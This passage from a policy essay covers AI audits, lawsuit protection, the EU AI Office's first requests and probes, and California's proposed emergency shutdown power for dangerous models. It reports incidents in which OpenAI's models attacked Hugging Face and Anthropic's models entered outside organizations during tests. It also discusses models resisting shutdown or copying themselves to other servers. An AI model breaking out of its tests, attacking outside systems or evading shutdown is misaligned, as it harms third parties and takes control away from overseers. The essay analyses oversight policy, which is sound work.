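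The usual objection is that companies will show less to an auditor who may report them, or will stop asking for advice. This is a real drawback for voluntary audits, which some companies buy to find their own mistakes. It matters less in Illinois, where the audit is compulsory and the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for it. A practical rule would require auditors to report immediate dangers to the state within a day, without waiting to finish the audit. Advisory work done by a different firm could stay private.

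### Audits in court

A company that buys an audit may hope to use it as a defense in court. Since 2018, Ohio has protected businesses from some lawsuits over data breaches if their security program reasonably follows a recognized framework. California's SB 813 offers less protection, because a court may consider the audit but need not accept it as proof of care.

Making a clean audit a full defense in lawsuits would weaken deterrence. A developer that sees a 1% chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit has an expected loss of $50 million a year. If a clean audit removed that risk, the developer's financial incentive to avoid the harm would fall by $50 million a year, and its incentive to find a lenient auditor would rise by the same amount.

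Government approval can protect a company from lawsuits even more than a private audit can. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that patients mostly could not sue under state law over the design of medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had approved after its full safety review. In 1996 it had refused the same protection to devices that went through a quicker process. If Congress requires government tests of AI models before release, it should state whether passing them limits lawsuits, or courts will have to decide.

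Any legal protection should cover only the model version and risks that the auditor or agency examined, and a company that withheld information should lose it. The protection also has to be modest, because AI tests can't yet justify the confidence that courts place in a full review of a heart valve.

An audit report can also be used as evidence against the developer, because a report that describes an unfixed fault shows that the developer knew about it. An Illinois act will require developers to publish their audit reports. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, but an injured person could still cite a report in an ordinary negligence case. Developers will therefore press auditors for mild wording, and may have their own lawyers commission the franker reviews to keep them confidential.

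### The EU's first cases

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, but by early December it had not fined any. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. In one set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

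A false or misleading answer can itself bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover. That helps regulators, because proving that an answer was false is easier than proving that a risk assessment was inadequate.

In October the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered three outside organizations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Two days later the Commission was still saying publicly that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI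 and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The cases may depend on whether the AI Act covers testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that it therefore does not cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's argument is stronger for any model that was on sale in Europe when the incident happened, since the exemption covers only the period before release. If the lawyers are right, the EU's large fines do not apply to purely internal use.

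Before imposing a fine, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93* page. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation by the Commission or experts it appoints has raised serious concern. A worrying report from an auditor the provider hired could prompt that evaluation but apparently not replace it. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

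Under rules adopted in July 2026, examiners evaluating a model may demand the same access as the provider's own employees, including to model weights, and can make the provider switch off logs of their activity. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage (European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026)). Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

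These safeguards take time. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against the social network X, in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. An AI case that took as long would end around the start of 2029, by which time the models involved would probably be obsolete. The power to act before proceedings open therefore matters more for safety than the fine.

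Politics could slow the cases further. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase the tension. A commissioner worried about tariffs has a reason to be lenient that is unrelated to the evidence.

The Commission also needs to learn about breaches that don't make the news. It has set up an anonymous channel for insiders at AI companies and a complaints route for businesses that build on someone else's model. According to Help Net Security, its general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a member of the public who suspects a breach of those duties has no equivalent route.

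### California's proposed shutdown power

California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state order a developer to stop a dangerous model immediately. Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that included a "kill switch", but in September 2026 he asked agencies to reconsider one (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

Developers would have the first responsibility for containing a dangerous model. They would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training runs, autonomous agents and users' access. Independent technical bodies would test these procedures regularly and check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers, according to the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*. The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act.

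Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. According to UA.News, officials would also have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed, and the state's emergency office would investigate afterwards.

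American law already allows orders like this. A 1977 law requires federal mine inspectors who find an imminent danger to order miners out at once, and the operator can contest the order later. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld similar orders against surface mines. But a mine inspector can measure the gas in a tunnel, while an official judging an AI model may have only test results that experts interpret differently.

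A mistaken order to halt for ten days would cost the developer in the earlier example up to $1.37 billion in revenue, and businesses that rely on its models would lose money too. Even so, if the halt would prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it would be worth the lost revenue whenever the chance of that disaster was above about 0.14%. Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe is a far higher standard. The power would probably work against agents that are visibly attacking a bank, but not against a model that has a 2% chance of hiding something terrible.

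One way to close that gap is to require stronger evidence for broader orders. Officials with a reasonable suspicion could cut a model's internet access for 72 hours, which costs relatively little and leaves most customers unaffected. They would still need compelling evidence to stop the whole model.

The threat of political misuse is harder to remove. In June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic disable two models for nearly three weeks without publishing the evidence. A governor with the power to shut down models could do the same to a company that had backed a rival. Court review is the main protection, but it helps only if a judge with access to the secret evidence hears the case within days. The law should also require the state to publish its reasons, with redactions, once the order ends.

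The state would also need people who could judge the evidence overnight. If embedded evaluators at each developer had to alert the emergency office directly, officials would not depend on the company's account of the danger.

California does not have this shutdown power yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to write it into law, and legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation but did not mention the shutdown power in the statement CalMatters quoted.

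Even a well-drafted order would reach only the systems that the developer and its cloud providers control. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to switch off. If a model's weights will be available for anyone to download, the state would have to act before release, because afterwards no single operator controls the model.
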